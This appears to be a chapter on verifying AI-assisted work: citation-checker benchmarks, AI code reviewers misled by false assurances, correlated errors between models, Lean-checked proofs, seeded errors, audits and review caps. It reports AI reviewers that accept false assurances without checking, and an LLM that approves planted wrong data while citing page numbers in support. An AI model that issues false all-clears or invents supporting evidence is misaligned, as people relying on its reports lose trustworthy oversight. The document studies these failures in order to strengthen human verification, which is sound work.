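The table gives each system's *recall*, the share of real errors that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are real errors. The *F1 score* combines the two:

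F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% across all five types but a precision of 40.8%, for an F1 score of 55.0%. Claude Code found fewer errors (62.8% recall) but raised far fewer false alarms (76.1% precision), and its F1 score of 68.8% was the best in the test. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a law firm might give recall more weight, because a missed false citation can harm it far more than an unnecessary lookup.

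False alarms matter more to someone in a hurry. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error, compared with 2% in the hypothetical brief, so a larger share of the flags in the brief would be false. The published figures imply roughly 40 false alarms per 100 sound citations for GPT-5 and six for Claude Code. In a brief with 30 citations, GPT-5 would wrongly flag about 12 and Claude Code about two.

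Suppose the lawyer has one hour, enough for 15 lookups, and starts with the flagged citations. The chance of filing a false one would drop from 26% to about 8% with GPT-5 and 11% with Claude Code. But nearly all of GPT-5's flags would be false alarms, and a lawyer who found the first eight flagged citations sound might well ignore the last four. With Claude Code, the lawyer may be tempted to stop after checking the two flagged citations, because a missing flag can reassure people, like a missing warning on medical advice. Stopping there would take less than ten minutes but leave a risk of about 20%.

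These estimates are rough, and the benchmark was easier than real work in some ways. For their nonexistent citations, Liu and colleagues invented whole series of law reports, whereas a chatbot usually invents a plausible volume and page in a real series. The passages were also short, with a median of two citations, while one brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Even on these passages, GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit 29.5% of the time, which accounted for more than a third of the missed errors the researchers analysed.

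Limited access to legal databases caused other mistakes. The free database lacked 132 of the real citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, wrongly flagged 65.9% of these, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Page numbers often appear only in subscription databases, which helps explain the poor results in the last row of the table. People without a lawyer are the least likely to have a subscription, so a checker that relies on free sources would be least reliable on the citations they cannot look up themselves.

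Such tools can still catch ordinary mistakes. GPT-5 found more than ten errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs, including "Roadway Express v. Pipe" for "Roadway Express v. Piper".

### AI reviewers and false assurances

A citation checker can compare a brief with a database, but other AI reviewers rely partly on another tool's reports, which may be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this by giving language models pieces of C and C++ code with a security flaw, along with the repaired versions. The models had to judge each piece safe or vulnerable using notes from a static analysis tool.

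Some of the notes were deliberately false. A false assurance was a note that the code contained a safety check when it didn't, and a false alarm was a note that a check was missing when it was there. A model could tell that either was false by reading the code.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable pieces when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. It correctly cleared 79% of the repaired pieces when the notes contained false alarms, compared with 67% when they were true, apparently because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any.

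An assurance seems to stop the model from looking for errors, much as a monitoring aid's silence did for the students in Skitka's experiment. Deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually find the error when asked to check.

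Instructions to be careful were unreliable for models too. The best wording raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the code researchers had used to choose that wording. On new code, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. Making verification a separate step and showing the reviewer which claims had failed worked better. This raised detection from 54% to 66% in a test on 300 new pairs, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.

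This is decent evidence for a separate verification step, though it comes mainly from one model evaluating code out of context. It also suggests that when one tool passes its results to another, a team with limited review time should check the all-clears first, because the second tool is more likely to re-examine the alarms on its own.

### When two models make the same mistake

A model from a second company may not provide an independent check on the output. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

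Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each reviewer accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% and the errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, about 4.2% do.

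Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models on claims with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. In one test, they read the models' judgments from their internal activity, and the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another way of reading the activity it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

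The formula shows why switching to a different model family helps so little. In the example above, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of cases that both models get wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%. An organisation choosing a second model should therefore usually care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

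*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge, and these errors persisted in more capable versions. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that an output is correct, unless at least one of them consults a source.

### Computer-checked proofs

The strongest automatic checks are in mathematics. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

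*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a proof that would take a person about 12,000 hours to read at one line per second, or six years of full-time work. Nobody has to read it, because Lean's core program, the *kernel*, checks every logical step. The work also exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. One was a flaw in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the team took another route to avoid it.

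This check takes little enough computation to run on everything, and it applies the same rules from the first line to the last. Its result doesn't depend on how the agents wrote the proof or how much anyone trusts them. The kernel can have faults, though. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could have let a malicious program get a false proof accepted as valid.

People must still read the statement that the computer has proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write the theorem as "aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3". Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this claim is false. Lean would accept the statement as properly written but reject any proof of it. A different mistake could produce a true statement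 that Lean can prove but that isn't the intended theorem.

A proof can also be correct without covering the result a reader cares about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 came with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a busy reader could easily take "checked in Lean" to mean that the computer had confirmed the main theorem.

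The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. A person could read that many, but Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

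Most office work has no such statement to prove. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the cited opinion, that a column adds up or that a link works, but no one can write down everything that would make a legal argument or a clinical note correct. Software tests have a similar gap, as in the shop discount example.

### Making it easier for people to check

A program that cannot complete a check may still reduce the work left for a person. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five experiments with 731 online workers. The workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some workers also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

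On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often workers accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, workers who saw the route accepted wrong suggestions less often, because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. In a small extra test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 workers who saw this accepted no wrong suggestions.

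Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Raising the reward for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also made workers accept fewer wrong suggestions. This supports the cost formula used earlier, since people checked more both when checking took less effort and when they gained more from it. But the drawn route always exposed the AI's mistake, while a language model's explanation may make a wrong answer look better, as ChatGPT's explanations may have done in Haduong and Smith's experiment.

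For text, the closest equivalent to the drawn route is probably a source extract beside each claim. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found that people verified direct quotations fastest. Reworded quotations took more than 40% longer to verify, and some text that combined or reinterpreted its sources took up to three times as long as direct quotations. Asking an AI tool for a fluent summary may therefore make the reviewer's job harder.

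*PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that shows evidence where it appears on a web page. Among 92 users, it raised accuracy from 65% to 77% and cut the average checking time from 73 seconds to 67. The time saved came from images and other non-text evidence, while checking text still took 70 seconds. Reviewers with a deadline need this kind of improvement in accuracy without extra checking time.

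Showing people extracts from the source alongside an AI's claims doesn't ensure that they act on them. *PaperTrail* (2026) gave 26 researchers AI answers about academic papers, with each claim matched to evidence from the source. They trusted these answers less than answers with ordinary citations, but didn't edit them any differently. Time pressure was one reason, along with slow software and a complicated display. The experiment was small, but it suggests that such a tool shouldn't be judged by whether it makes users more sceptical.

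Software should also copy the extract directly from the source file, because an extract written by a model can be fabricated, as happened at Ars Technica. Even an exact copy can be misleading out of context. Extracts are also little help with omission errors, because software cannot attach an extract to a missing claim.

### Seeded errors

Organisations can measure how well their reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors in the material they check. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Planted errors also give reviewers some practice and feedback when real errors are rare. This might counteract the low-prevalence effect, as bursts of frequent targets did in Wolfe's laboratory work.

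The results can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a law firm plants 20 false citations in a month's drafts, and its reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught about 75% of both. The drafts therefore had about 30 / 0.75 = 40 real errors, and about ten remain. This estimate is rough because, with so few planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, which would leave between three and 29 real errors.

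The estimate is misleading if the planted errors are easier to find than real ones. The workers in Beck's experiment caught most wrong digits but missed most figures that broke the definitions. A firm that planted only invented cases could get a reassuring result while its reviewers missed most altered quotations.

Somebody must also remove every planted error before release, or the test itself could put a false citation in front of a judge. The safest way is to keep a list of the planted errors and have the filing system block any document that still contains one.

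Seeded errors can also be used to test AI reviewers. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into data that people had extracted from documents, then asked a language model to check the data against the originals. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers in support. Newer models may do better, but an organisation could test its own tool this way before letting it replace a human reviewer.

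### Random audits

In a random audit, a reviewer fully checks a sample of finished work, which measures real errors without the need to plant any. An audit can also reveal problems that nobody complained about, such as the errors that Zhou and colleagues found in signed medical notes. For AI-assisted work, the reviewer could check whether anyone opened the sources, since a document may be correct even if nobody checked it.

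The prospect of an audit might also make people more careful. In the earlier example, a discovered error costs the lawyer $2,000, and a $20 lookup is worthwhile only if someone would discover at least 56% of false citations. Opponents and judges discover 25%. If an audit finds every false citation in a brief and costs the lawyer the same $2,000, the firm would have to audit about 41% of briefs to make the lookup worthwhile. If each discovery cost the lawyer $4,000, auditing 4% would be enough.

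Like the courts' penalties, the prospect of an audit may not deter people just before a deadline. An audit after filing also comes too late for the court that received the brief. Audits mainly help managers find out that checking has declined before an opponent or a patient does.

### Staged release and rollback

A software team can release a change to a small share of users, watch for problems, and then extend or undo it. This limits the damage from errors that every earlier check missed. Suppose a fault affects one customer in 1,000 and the team first releases the change to 1,000 customers. The chance that the fault affects at least one of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 customers, it is over 99%.

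Someone still has to notice the error during the first stage. The shop's wrong discount wouldn't cause a crash, so the team would have to check a sample of orders against the discount rule to catch it. A team in a hurry may also shorten the first stage, so the release system should enforce a minimum time.

Amazon's outages illustrate both the benefit and the difficulty of containing failures. According to the company, the December 2025 failure stayed within one region, but in a later incident one team's mistake spread further than it should have. These cases don't show how often containment works.

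A *rollback*, which restores the earlier version, works best when nobody has yet relied on the new one. A team can reverse a change to a website in minutes, but it cannot undo a judge's reading of a false citation or collect every copy of a printed newspaper. Readers could have used the claims in KPMG's report long before the firm withdrew it. Documents like these need their main check before release, although a publisher can also record who received each version so that it can send corrections.

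Organisations can also reduce human review in stages. The Swedish mammography trial did this with a comparison group and a preset limit on acceptable harm. A hospital or law firm could run a smaller trial by giving a random half of its documents the shorter review and then auditing both halves.

### Caps on output

None of these measures helps much if people produce more than anyone can review. A cap on the review queue prevents that by stopping new work when the queue is full. In the earlier example, one reviewer can properly check 10 software changes a day, and an AI tool lets the team produce 20. If the system accepts no new change while 10 are waiting, programmers have to help with reviews, improve the tests or produce less. The reviewer no longer has to shorten each review to keep up.

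A cap on releases gives up some of the speed that led the team to adopt the tool. A uniform cap would also delay harmless changes as much as dangerous ones. A team could exempt low-risk work, as many public software projects already seem to do informally when they merge tests written by AI agents without review. It would then need to audit a sample of the exempt work.

A cap also has to limit the right quantity. At the company that doubled its output with AI, pull requests grew in both number and size, and a limit on number alone would have encouraged programmers to submit even larger ones. A limit on lines of code would be harder to evade. The equivalent for legal briefs is a limit on the number of citations.

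The case for caps on release rests here on the arithmetic of queues, which shows that a cap can give reviewers more time but not that they will use it to check the output. At Cigna, doctors reportedly signed denials in batches without opening the files, and having fewer cases would not by itself have made them open the files. An employer who introduces a cap should also record whether reviewers consult the source, and should not penalize them for the time this takes.
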